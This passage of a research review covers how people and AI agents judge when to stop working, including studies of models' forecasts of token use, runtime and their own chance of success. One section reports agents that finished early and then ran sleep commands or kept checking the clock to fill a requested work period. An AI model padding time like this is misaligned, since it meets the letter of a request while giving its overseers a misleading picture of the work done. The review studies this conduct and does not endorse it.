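People's decisions to give up are harder to defend. In *It's Time to Opt Out*, Ackerman (2026) proposes a model that combines the diminishing criterion, a limit on the time people will spend on one problem, and a rule for giving up. People give up whenever their confidence falls below a certain level, which stays the same however long they have been working. Her first experiment tested the model with verbal analogies such as "chick is to hen as calf is to what?" A correct answer earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and giving up earned nothing.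 The table shows the results for Israeli undergraduates and for two online groups that differed only in the wording of the give-up button.

| Group | Share given up | Average time, answers submitted | Average time, items given up | Confidence, answers submitted | Confidence, items given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, "I don't know" | 13% | 30.1 s | 32.1 s | 73% | 30% |
| Online, "I don't know" | 13% | 11.9 s | 17.3 s | 81% | 39% |
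| Online, "Better skip it" | 15% | 13.1 s | 19.6 s | 80% | 37% |

For submitted answers, the correlation between time and confidence was between −0.29 and −0.40, as a diminishing criterion predicts. For items that people gave up on, it was close to zero, which fits a constant level for giving up.

People chose sensibly which items to give up on. Participants had to enter an answer before they could withdraw it, so Ackerman could check the withdrawn answers. In the online "I don't know" group, 34 percent of these were correct, and submitting them would have lost participants about 0.6 points per answer on average. But in both online groups, people spent more time per item on those they gave up on than on those they submitted, and the abandoned items took up about a fifth of their total time. An agent can abandon the right tasks and still waste much of its budget by doing so late.

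Giving up also depends on knowing that something is wrong. On the word puzzles in an earlier experiment, people gave up about 25 percent of the time, and 55 percent of the answers they submitted were correct. On trick questions they gave up only 7 percent of the time, although only about 35 percent of their answers were correct. In one well-known trick question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People are confident in their wrong answers to such questions, so they see no reason to keep thinking or to give up. A stopping rule based on confidence fails when confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

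### Forecasting a whole task

People's forecasts are much worse for longer projects than for clicks, chess moves and puzzles, which take seconds or minutes. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even with experience of similar tasks that ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55, and only about 30 percent finished by the date they had predicted. Their forecasts for the case where everything went as badly as possible averaged 49 days, still less than the actual average.

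Buehler, Griffin and Ross found that people predicting how long their own work will take focus on their plan for the task and make little use of their past record. When the researchers asked participants to connect their past experience with the task at hand, their optimism about completion times largely disappeared. People predicting someone else's completion time tended to overestimate it.

An outsider with records of past runs could remove a steady bias from an agent's estimates, as in the earlier comparison of fixed and self-chosen amounts. Such a bias can be large. Multiplying each thesis student's forecast by 1.6 would have made the average about right, but it would not have shown which students were going to be late, so the individual errors would remain. The forecasts also counted calendar days, including days when the students did other things, so they are weaker evidence about whether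 people misjudge the amount of work in a task.

Differences in practice and feedback may explain why the chess players did so much better than the students. An active chess player has made thousands of timed moves and sees the result of every game, while a student writes one honours thesis. Lieder and Griffiths's method requires that people have had enough relevant experience to learn a good strategy, and they expect it to work poorly for rare or unfamiliar situations.

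### Deadlines that other people set

If people forecast long tasks badly, a limit set by someone else might help them. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, tested this in two settings. In the first, professionals taking a course had to write three papers. One class was given evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other class chose their own, with a penalty for missing them. They could have put all three deadlines on the last day, but most committed to earlier dates, although this gave them no advantage in grading. The class with fixed deadlines still received slightly higher grades, about 89 compared with 86. Students who had set their deadlines late accounted for much of the gap. Other differences between the two classes might also have affected the grades.

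The second study was an experiment in which sixty students had three weeks to proofread three texts. They earned money for each error they found and lost money for each day they were late. Some had a deadline every week, some chose their own deadlines, and some had a single deadline at the end. The students with weekly deadlines found the most errors, those with self-chosen deadlines came second, and those with only a final deadline found the fewest. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they procrastinate and will limit themselves to prevent it, but don't choose the best limits.

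Later field experiments give more support to the claim that people want to set their own deadlines than to the claim that deadlines help them finish. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011), in *Field and online experiments on self-control*, paid students to complete a set number of hours of supervised study over several weeks. Some could arrange the hours as they liked, while others had to meet intermediate targets. The targets did not increase the share of students who finished. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, found that many students wanted to set deadlines for themselves, but the deadlines did not appear to raise completion rates. They also found signs that repeating similar tasks helped many students control their procrastination on their own.

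The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Ariely and Wertenbroch counted the errors students found in a text, so a student who rushed on the last day did worse even if all the work was complete. The later experiments mainly measured whether people finished. Intermediate targets can also do harm, because a student who falls behind one week may lose the chance to catch up the next. So there isn't firm evidence that imposed deadlines generally improve people's work. There is stronger evidence that many people want limits on their own future choices.

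When a single decision has a deadline, people should in theory require less and less evidence as time runs out, since any answer is better than none. Their last answers before the deadline should then be little better than guesses. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, tested this by asking people to judge the direction of moving dots within 800 or 1,000 milliseconds. Accuracy fell only slightly for the slowest answers and stayed well above chance. A model in which people require the same amount of evidence throughout a trial could explain even this small decline. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues suggest that such decisions are over too quickly for people to change how much evidence they require partway through. Chess players, who have seconds or minutes, do adapt to their time limit, so telling someone the limit helps only if they have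 time to react to it.

### Could any behaviour pass as rational?

One objection to resource-rational analysis is that a researcher can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing a suitable cost. Suppose a person faces the earlier series of checks, worth 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. Stopping after three is optimal if a check costs 1, and stopping after six is optimal if it costs 0.1. If the researcher can choose the cost after seeing how many checks the person made, no number of checks would count against the theory.

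Bates, Sims and Jacobs make a broader version of this objection in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. They point out that the method limits time in one analysis, memory in another and attention in a third. They argue that without a rule for what counts as a limit, researchers may overfit their data and tell "just-so" stories. They would instead use the same limit in every analysis, a cap on how much information the mind can carry.

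Lieder and Griffiths reply that the mind does have several kinds of limit, and that their method requires researchers to support an assumed limit with evidence or test it afterwards. A model whose cost was estimated from some behaviour should have to predict other behaviour. If the stakes in the checking example double, the checks are worth 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 and so on. The person who stopped after three checks should now make exactly four, and the model is wrong if they make any other number.

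The reply is convincing in principle, and the two largest studies described here partly satisfy it. The planning researchers had to estimate how heavily to penalise each click, but their model also predicted which circles people would click and how this would change from one web to another, and they scored it on data they had not used to fit it. In the fourth experiment, however, where participants planned a road trip, the best policy predicted behaviour better than its rivals only after the researchers added a preference for looking ahead in order. The chess study used wins and losses, not thinking times, to measure how much spending time hurts a player's chances. But to predict thinking times from that measure, Russek and colleagues had to assume how long a computation takes a person, and they chose the scale freely. Their result therefore supports the shape of the relationship between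 benefit and time, but not its overall level.

Lieder and Griffiths also concede that a successful model does not prove that people are rational. They write that the resources that thinking uses are still so hard to measure in practice that a resource-rational model can be difficult to refute. They treat the assumption of optimal thinking as a way to find good hypotheses about the mind. On that reading, figures such as the 86 percent for planning depend on the resource use that the model assumes and do not measure the quality of human judgment in general.

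### From people to machines

People can stop thinking at roughly the right time without calculating the value of another thought. Self-chosen stopping therefore doesn't require good explicit forecasts, and practice with quick feedback may be enough. But this applies to an AI agent only if its training supplied something comparable. A chess player who thinks too long loses on time, while an agent whose developer pays for its tokens may never have had a reason to save them. People also stop too early on trick questions because they are confident in a wrong answer, and any system that stops when it is confident will make the same mistake.

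The size of a language model's bias can't be inferred from the size of the human one. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including many optimistic schedules, so they might underestimate how long their own work will take, as the thesis students did. They might also overestimate it by giving the hours a person would need for a task that takes a model minutes. Measuring the bias requires testing the models' own forecasts.

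The deadline experiments transfer least well to AI agents. Ariely and Wertenbroch attribute the benefit of early deadlines to procrastination, in which people put off unpleasant work because something else is more attractive today. An agent running a single task has no such alternative and usually starts at once. A token cap may still be useful if the agent's estimates are wrong or its owner has a fixed budget, but research on procrastination isn't evidence for that.

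The methods of these experiments transfer to AI agents better than the results do. Russek and colleagues had to use a chess program as a stand-in for a human player doing more or less thinking. With a language model, a researcher can save a run partway through and continue it many times from that point, giving some copies more computation than others. Researchers can't do this with people, who remember the first attempt. The average difference in results between the two groups of copies is the benefit of the extra computation for that model in that situation.

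## Tests of whether models know what a task will take

A researcher can test a language model's forecast by asking the model how many tokens or minutes a task will take, running the task in a fresh session and comparing the forecast with the actual figure. In such tests on coding agents, token forecasts have mostly been too low, while current agents' forecasts in minutes have mostly been too high.

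### How much the cost of one task varies

Token use varies by chance between runs of the same task, which limits how accurate any forecast can be. Bai and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software with tests that check each fix. Eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, tried every task four times in the same harness. On average, a model's longest run on a task used about twice as many tokens as its shortest, though it sometimes used 30 times as many.

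Even a developer who knew a task's typical cost exactly would therefore mispredict the cost of single runs. If the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve and the most expensive of four runs costs twice as much as the least expensive, that developer's predictions would typically be off by a factor of about 1.3. Any larger typical error comes from not knowing enough about the task or the agent.

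When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, so the most expensive runs did not give the best results. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. A cap at the intermediate cost might still have lost some fixes, because hard tasks can need long runs and some runs become expensive only after going wrong.

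People are not good at predicting how many tokens a task will take either. Software engineers' ratings of how long a professional would need for each task had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the number of tokens agents used. About 7 percent of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A developer who sets each cap by how hard the task looks will therefore often set it too high or too low.

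The number of tokens a task takes also depends on the model. On the 100 tasks that no model solved, GPT-5 used less than half a million tokens more than on the 230 that every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more.

### Forecasts of token use

Bai and colleagues then had each agent predict its own token use. The agent could read the code and run the existing tests, but they told it not to fix the bug and to report only how many input and output tokens it expected each phase of the work to take.

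The forecasts predicted actual token use only weakly. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Even after the best possible rescaling, a forecast with that correlation explains only 15 percent of the variance in token use, which makes the typical error about 8 percent smaller than always guessing the average.

All eight models tended to underestimate token use. They underestimated input tokens the most, with forecasts staying within a narrow range while actual use grew into the millions. Most input tokens come from re-reading the conversation so far.

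The instructions included a worked example with a forecast of 1,268,500 tokens, which might have influenced the answers. Bai and colleagues removed the example and tested the two models that still followed the instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models' forecasts became even lower, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. The example had therefore improved the forecasts and did not cause the underestimates.

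Forecasting also takes tokens, and even a perfect forecast saves none if it takes more tokens than the task. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to forecast a task as to do it. Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as many tokens to forecast the task as to do it, and GPT-5.2 used less than 6 percent as many.

A developer choosing between the agent's judgment and a fixed limit needs to know whether the agent's forecasts are more accurate than one number used for every task. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 144 of the same bug reports with six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's forecasts were off by 152,000 tokens on average, compared with 179,000 for always guessing the median of earlier runs and 144,000 for a separate program trained on such runs. Across the six models, the forecasts the models made before a run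 had errors 12 to 22 percent smaller than those of the median guess.

The agents' forecasts were only slightly better than always guessing the median. Guessing the median requires records of similar tasks, which a developer with a new kind of task doesn't have. But it uses no tokens, while an elaborate forecast could use up GPT-5.4's advantage of 27,000 tokens.

The models were also overconfident in their forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues asked them for ranges that should contain the true total 90 percent of the time, but the ranges they gave before the run contained it only 53 percent of the time. An agent that set its budget at the top of its range would run out much more often than its forecast implied.

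A model's internal activity may contain information about length that its stated forecasts leave out. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, found that a linear formula applied to the internal activity of small language models can estimate how many tokens remain in a response. When a model wrote "Wait", a sign that it was reconsidering, the estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average. The study covered single responses, whose length depends only on the model, whereas the length of an agent's run also depends on what its tools return.

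### Forecasts of tasks that take seconds

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how long each of 68 tasks would take them. The tasks ranged from a "hello world" program to a regular-expression engine, and most took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times the true duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, had median forecasts of 0.55 and 0.78 times the true duration, but their forecasts did not correlate significantly with how long the tasks took.

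An agent that consistently overestimates or consistently underestimates durations might still know which of two tasks will take longer. On random pairs, which often differed by a factor of two to four, the models were almost always right. On 26 pairs chosen to be difficult, they were right 46 to 58 percent of the time, which is close to chance. In eleven of these pairs, the task labelled easier took longer, and GPT-5 chose correctly on only two of them. Garikaparthi concludes that models judge duration by how complex a task sounds. That may be right, but in four of the eleven pairs the durations differed by less than a second, which would rarely matter when planning a run.

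Neither model seems to have allowed properly for its own reasoning, since its forecasts fell relative to the true duration when it reasoned for longer. As GPT-5's reasoning effort rose from minimal to high, its median forecast fell from 7.8 to 3.8 times the true duration, because the runs became longer. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B wrote three to five times as many tokens, and its median forecast fell from 0.78 to 0.59 times the true duration.

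Feedback helped, but after being told the size of its error on one task, GPT-5 still missed by a factor of two to four on individual new tasks. The models were no more accurate when estimating how long completed tasks had taken. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. They had no access to a clock, so they could only guess from the text.

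### Forecasts by current agents

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models on much longer work. It used 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including science questions, software repair, computer use and machine-learning research, and removed the benchmarks' time limits. Each model ran in its developer's own harness: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

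The tests cover three skills: forecasting how long a task will take, working for a requested time, and estimating afterwards how long a run took. In the table, a typical error of 2 means the figure was typically double or half what it should have been.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median runtime when free to stop | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
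| Typical error of forecasts | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical deviation from the requested time | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in runtime when the request grew 16-fold | 1.9-fold | 5.0-fold | 12.1-fold |
| Typical error afterwards, time cues removed | 2.6 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

All three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, although Sol typically needed only 6 minutes. The agents distinguished long tasks from short ones. When one task took ten times as long as another, Fable and Sol forecast that it would take about eight times as long on average, and Astra about thirteen times.

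In an earlier trial by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted that almost every program they had to rebuild would take about an hour and a half. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so it looked well calibrated. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its similar forecasts were about four times too high. Neither agent was good at telling long tasks from short ones. The newer agents do better, but their tasks were also much more varied, which makes long and short ones easier to tell apart.

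Sol's forecasts were about three times too high on average, compared with 1.4 times for Astra and 1.3 times for Fable. A developer with records of past runs could divide Sol's forecasts by three, which would reduce its typical error from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6 if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Correcting the other two agents' forecasts for their average overestimate would barely help, because most of their error varies from one forecast to the next. After correction, each agent would still typically miss by a factor of about 2.5 or more. Chance alone would cause a typical error of only 1.3 times if runtimes vary between runs as much as token counts do.

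Models may overestimate because they learned about durations from people. In another preliminary study, though, Fable 5 forecast that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as Fable 5 itself, and Sol forecast about three times as long. So the models don't just repeat human times. They may adjust for their own speed but by too little, which would make their errors the opposite of the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

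### Working for a requested time

To test the second skill, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added an instruction to work on the task "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Each agent did each task three times, typically with each request four times as long as the last, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The longest request was 60 hours. The agents could check a clock. They could keep working past the requested time, but a hidden cutoff ended any run that reached twice the task's longest request.

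Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. It usually ran over when asked to work for the shortest times, and it stopped early on 89 percent of the longest requests, typically after less than a third of the requested time. The requested time had more effect on benchmarks with open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. Asking for 16 times as long made Fable work about 8 times as long on those benchmarks, compared with 1.6 times on the others. Sol ran late on 91 percent of the shortest requests but was on time for 64 percent of the longest. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on short requests.

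Fable and the other two agents ran in different harnesses, so the harness could have caused the difference in their behavior. To check this, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. Fable still largely ignored the requests, and Astra still responded strongly to them. Changing the harness had about a fifth of the effect of changing the model.

Fable forecast runtimes most accurately but was the worst at keeping to requested times. Astra was the best at keeping to them, although its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9. A model can be good at one skill and bad at the other because they need different information. An agent can keep to a requested time by checking the clock as it works and stopping when the time is up, even if it doesn't know how long the task needs. To forecast a runtime, it has to predict its own steps, its tools'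 delays and the mistakes it will have to undo, and it can't correct the forecast later.

To keep to a requested time, an agent must also check the clock early enough and act on the instruction. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one chemistry question, Fable thought for ten minutes before it checked the clock. It then wrote that it was checking "so I can pace this against the 1.25-minute window", and answered after 15 minutes.

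An agent with a disclosed time budget mainly needs the skill Astra is good at, while an agent that chooses its own stopping point needs to make the forecasts that all three are mediocre at. The experiment tests time budgets only indirectly, because it asked agents to fill the time rather than stay within it. Under a cap, only overruns would matter. The agents were closer together on overruns, with 41 percent of Fable's runs, 48 percent of Sol's and 34 percent of Astra's exceeding the requested time by more than 5 percent.

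### Why some runs ended in waiting

An agent can also end on time without having worked for the whole period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 on-time runs in which Astra worked with tools. In 11 of them, the result was still changing in the last fifth of the run or a necessary job was still running. In 24, Astra was re-checking earlier work. In the other 14, it had apparently finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Sol slept in 3 of 13 such runs. These samples are small, and Astra slept in only 9 percent of the wider set of 158 runs that the researchers could classify.

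The instruction asked the agent to finish the task and to work for the full period. An agent that finishes 20 minutes into a requested hour can stop early or look for more to do. If it finds nothing, it can wait, which satisfies the wording of the request and has no downside for the agent. Fable rarely kept to the requested time, so it had less reason to wait, but it did wait on one science question. It had an answer about 20 seconds into the requested 75, then checked the clock repeatedly until the time had passed.

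An agent that stops too early would benefit from a minimum amount of work, as the theory of limits suggests. These runs show why that minimum shouldn't be set in minutes. An agent can fill the time by sleeping, which uses hardly any tokens, or by re-checking its work, which uses tokens whether or not it finds anything. A developer could instead specify the work to be done, for example by asking the agent to test three more possible causes of a fault.

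### Why more time rarely raised the score

The longest request for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score was higher with the longest request than with the shortest on only 23 to 25 percent of tasks, and the same on nearly two thirds.

Padding is only part of the reason. On the longest request, Astra ran about 12 times longer and improved on 23 percent of tasks, while Fable ran only about twice as long and improved on about the same share. If wasted time were the main problem, Astra should have gained more, because it used far more of the requested time.

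The tasks left little room for extra time to improve scores. About half of them are graded pass or fail, so a better but still incomplete solution gains nothing. Averaged over all requests, Astra answered 96 percent of one set of science questions correctly and scored only 3 percent on a set of web-research tasks. Extra time adds little when an agent can already solve a problem in a minute, or when it can't solve it at all. The agents also often ran past the shortest requests, so those requests limited them less than intended.

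Extra time sometimes made a large difference. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36 percent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 percent when asked to work for an hour. However, each agent tried each task only once at each requested length, so some of the changes in score were luck. Astra's score fell on roughly 13 percent of tasks when it had more time. If luck lowers scores about as often as it raises them, and extra time itself does no harm, then extra time helped Astra on only about a tenth of tasks.

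### Estimates after the fact

For the third skill, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked each agent how long its run had taken. The answers were almost exact when the agents had a tool that showed the elapsed time. They were still good without this tool, and changed little when the agents had only the transcript and no tools.

The transcripts contained many clues to elapsed time, such as file dates, log timestamps and reports of how many seconds a test had taken. When the researchers removed these clues, Sol's typical error rose from 1.07 to 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Agents therefore seem to work out elapsed time from such clues. This fits Garikaparthi's finding that models gave poor estimates when they had seen no timestamps.

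However, the versions without time clues also left out the models' hidden reasoning, so the comparison changed two things. That reasoning makes up most of the run on a science question, so an agent given only the question and a short answer has little to judge by. Without the science questions, the typical errors were much smaller, at 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

A developer can easily give an agent access to a clock and have the harness supply a token count. These show the agent how much time and how many tokens it has used, even if it has no sense of time, but not how much work remains.

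### Why token forecasts run low and time forecasts run high

Bai and colleagues found that coding agents underestimated how many tokens they would use, while Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents overestimated how many minutes they would take. The studies used different units, models, tasks and harnesses, and providers ran the models at different speeds.

GPT-5 forecast too few tokens for the bug reports but too many seconds in Garikaparthi's tests, so newer models alone don't explain the difference. The tasks in those tests took seconds, whereas the bug reports took many rounds of work.

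Task length may explain some of the older results. If forecasts vary less than what tasks actually take, they will be too high for small tasks and too low for large ones. GPT-4o followed this pattern when Garikaparthi gave it six tasks with tools. Its forecasts were 11 and 15 times the true duration on two tasks that took about ten seconds, and between 0.4 and 2 times on four that took about ten minutes. The explanation fits the current agents less well, because their forecasts rise almost in proportion to runtime.

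The unit probably matters because of re-reading. In the earlier example of 20 rounds with 5,000 new tokens each, an agent that expects the right number of rounds but forgets about re-reading forecasts 100,000 tokens for a run that uses 1.05 million. If it also allows a minute per round when each takes 20 seconds, it forecasts 20 minutes for a run of less than 7. It has then predicted the number of rounds correctly, but its token forecast is far too low and its time forecast is three times too high. Forecasts fell further short for input tokens than for output tokens, which supports this explanation, but re-reading doesn't explain why the output forecasts were also too low, since output tokens involve none.

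Token estimates can also be too high. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs, then asked how many tokens the solution had required. The estimates were about 24 percent too high when a model had expressed worry about running out of room, and 19 percent too low when it had not. Igbinedion and colleagues argue that overestimating leads models to give up. But giving up early could also make an estimate look too high, because the model uses fewer tokens.

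Serving speed affects only the forecasts of time. In Garikaparthi's example, 200 tokens of code take 4 seconds on a fast chip and 20 on a slower one, and the model cannot observe the difference as it writes. If a run is mostly text generation, serving Sol at a third of the speed would make its time forecasts about right on average, although Sol would know no more about its tasks. Fable's and Astra's average overestimates are so small that an ordinary change in speed could turn them into underestimates.

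The data provide little evidence about how the harness affects the forecasts. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses, they tested how well agents kept to requested times but did not repeat the forecasts.

The results therefore rule out model generation as the whole explanation and make re-reading a likely part of it. They cannot separate the effect of the unit from the effects of the task type, harness or serving speed, because no study here asked one agent to estimate both tokens and minutes on the same runs. A simple experiment could do this. Asking for the number of rounds as well could show whether the agent misjudges the work itself or only converts it badly into tokens and minutes.

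An agent that makes both errors may take on work that isn't worth its tokens and decline work it has time for. A cap helps only with the first error, as with the biased agents in the theory of limits, so the developer would also have to scale down the agent's time forecasts.

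## Tests of whether models can tell how a task is going

Even an agent that can accurately forecast how much compute a task will take has to judge whether it will succeed before deciding to continue. Researchers test this judgement by asking a model how likely it is to succeed, whether the task is still possible, or how much of it is done. The probabilities models give are usually too high, and until a run is nearly over, they do little to distinguish runs that will succeed from those that will fail.

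### Contracts that pay or lose a dollar

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks before having them attempt it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

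In a second experiment, the model acted as a contractor and was offered nine tasks one after another. For each task, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined the contract. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. The model could see the record of its earlier contracts. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of $4.50 over the nine.

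GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at nearly the same rate and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first. Their discrimination improved only slightly, so most of the gain came from accepting less work. Declining contracts at random would have earned nothing, so the successful models must have had some useful discrimination from the start, but it earned them little while they accepted almost everything. For example, a model that accepts 90 percent of the tasks it can solve and 80 percent of those it can't earns 5 cents per contract. If it accepts 65 and 35 percent instead, it takes half of all contracts and earns 15 cents.

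The choices were roughly rational given the models' own probabilities. For each model and level of profit so far, Barkan and colleagues looked for a cutoff probability above which the model accepted and below which it declined. These cutoffs predicted nearly all the decisions. They were above the break-even point of 50 percent, so the models were averse to risk. A model with a cutoff of 80 percent that gives itself a 90 percent chance should accept, since it expects to earn 80 cents, but if its true chance is 50 percent, it will earn nothing on average. The cutoffs also explain how acceptances could fall much further than the stated probabilities did. When many estimates are just above the cutoff, a small drop can put them all below it, and the model then declines those tasks.

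This is only limited evidence of rationality. The model had to write its probability and its decision in the same reply, which encourages consistency. Barkan and colleagues also checked that the decisions fitted a utility function that rises with profit, but the decisions were almost certain to pass. At a cutoff of *p*, the model is indifferent, so *p* times the utility gained from winning a dollar equals (1 − *p*) times the utility lost from losing one. For any cutoff between 0 and 1, some rising utility function satisfies this equation. The consistent cutoffs do show that decisions followed the stated probabilities, so a developer who corrects the probabilities should get better decisions.

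The choice was also easier than it would be in practice, because Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that every model solved and 193 that none did. A model could do well by recognizing tasks that are hard for all models, without any information about its own abilities. On the other hand, the models had to answer without hidden reasoning, because otherwise they could have solved the task before forecasting. Even after repeated failures, every model's average forecast stayed above 50 percent.

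### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates made at different stages of a task. Three coding agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose fixes usually span several files. For each agent, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success from the task description and the code, from part of the recorded run, or from the finished patch. The second agent could read files but could not run tests.

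| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, with instructions to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

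The models' confidence fell while they worked and rose again once they had a finished patch. The fall brought their average estimates closer to the actual success rates, but estimates fell in both successful and failed runs, and the two averages stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. A falling estimate is therefore a poor reason to stop a run. Claude's average estimate was so low at the three-quarter mark that ending every run with an estimate below 50 percent would have ended more than half of its successful runs.

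Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after it, although the agent had seen less. The AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from the difficulty of the task. On a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent first estimated a 45 percent chance of success because it doubted that anyone could find the right internal setting without outside documentation. After reading a tidy patch that in fact failed, it estimated 82 percent.

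Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence but more than doubled the price of a review, from 23 to 52 cents. For GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates by almost the same amount for good patches (11 points) and bad ones (12 points). A developer with records of past reviews could get better calibration by rescaling the ordinary estimates. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, as they would if the instruction helped the models tell the two apart, but these differences may be due to chance.

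In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself how confident it was after every tool call, on 499 of the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, even on runs that failed, whereas Claude Opus became much less confident in Kaddour and colleagues' test. The two tests used different models and also different questions, since Kaddour and colleagues told a separate agent to watch for signs of confusion. The average level of confidence may therefore depend heavily on how a developer asks for it, so a cutoff that works in one setup may fail in another. Only four of the ten models that Barkan and colleagues tested distinguished successful runs from failed ones significantly better after submitting their work than at the first step, and models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

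Final estimates were much better in a test of web research and expert-level questions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through a run and still below 0.70 at 90 percent, but it reached 0.85 at the final step. The results probably differ from those in coding because a research agent can check a candidate answer against the clues in the question, while a coding agent hasn't seen the tests its patch has to pass.

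Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to what they call path switching. An agent's confidence in a line of search it is about to abandon is a poor predictor of whether its final answer will be correct. In one set of web-research questions, 87 percent of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, such as "let me try a different approach", and the average run had 8.5. Confidence and correctness were almost unrelated before the last switch, but their correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 in the five steps after it. If this explanation is right, poor self-knowledge is only part of the problem, because nobody could tell halfway through a run how it will end.

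### Hard tasks and bad runs

An agent can score well on AUROC just by recognizing which tasks are hard. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks equally often and solves one 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent of the time. If it always forecasts a 90 percent chance of success on the first and 10 percent on the second, its AUROC is 0.90, even though its forecasts do not distinguish successful runs from failed ones on either task. These forecasts would help a developer choose which tasks to assign, but would not help anyone decide whether to restart a run that has gone wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model.

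Training seems to help agents recognize hard tasks more than it helps them recognize failing attempts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent that did simulated household tasks and received rewards for stating confidence that matched the outcome. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rates, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. The trained agent could recognize tasks it would fail from its first step, but it was worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

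### A forecast at every step

Lin and colleagues tested forecasts of cost and success together. They replayed recorded runs and, at every turn but the last, had the model either give a range for the remaining cost or answer "impossible". In long coding runs, the model answered only at a sample of turns. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, made these forecasts for box-pushing puzzles, search questions, bug reports and the simulated warehouse.

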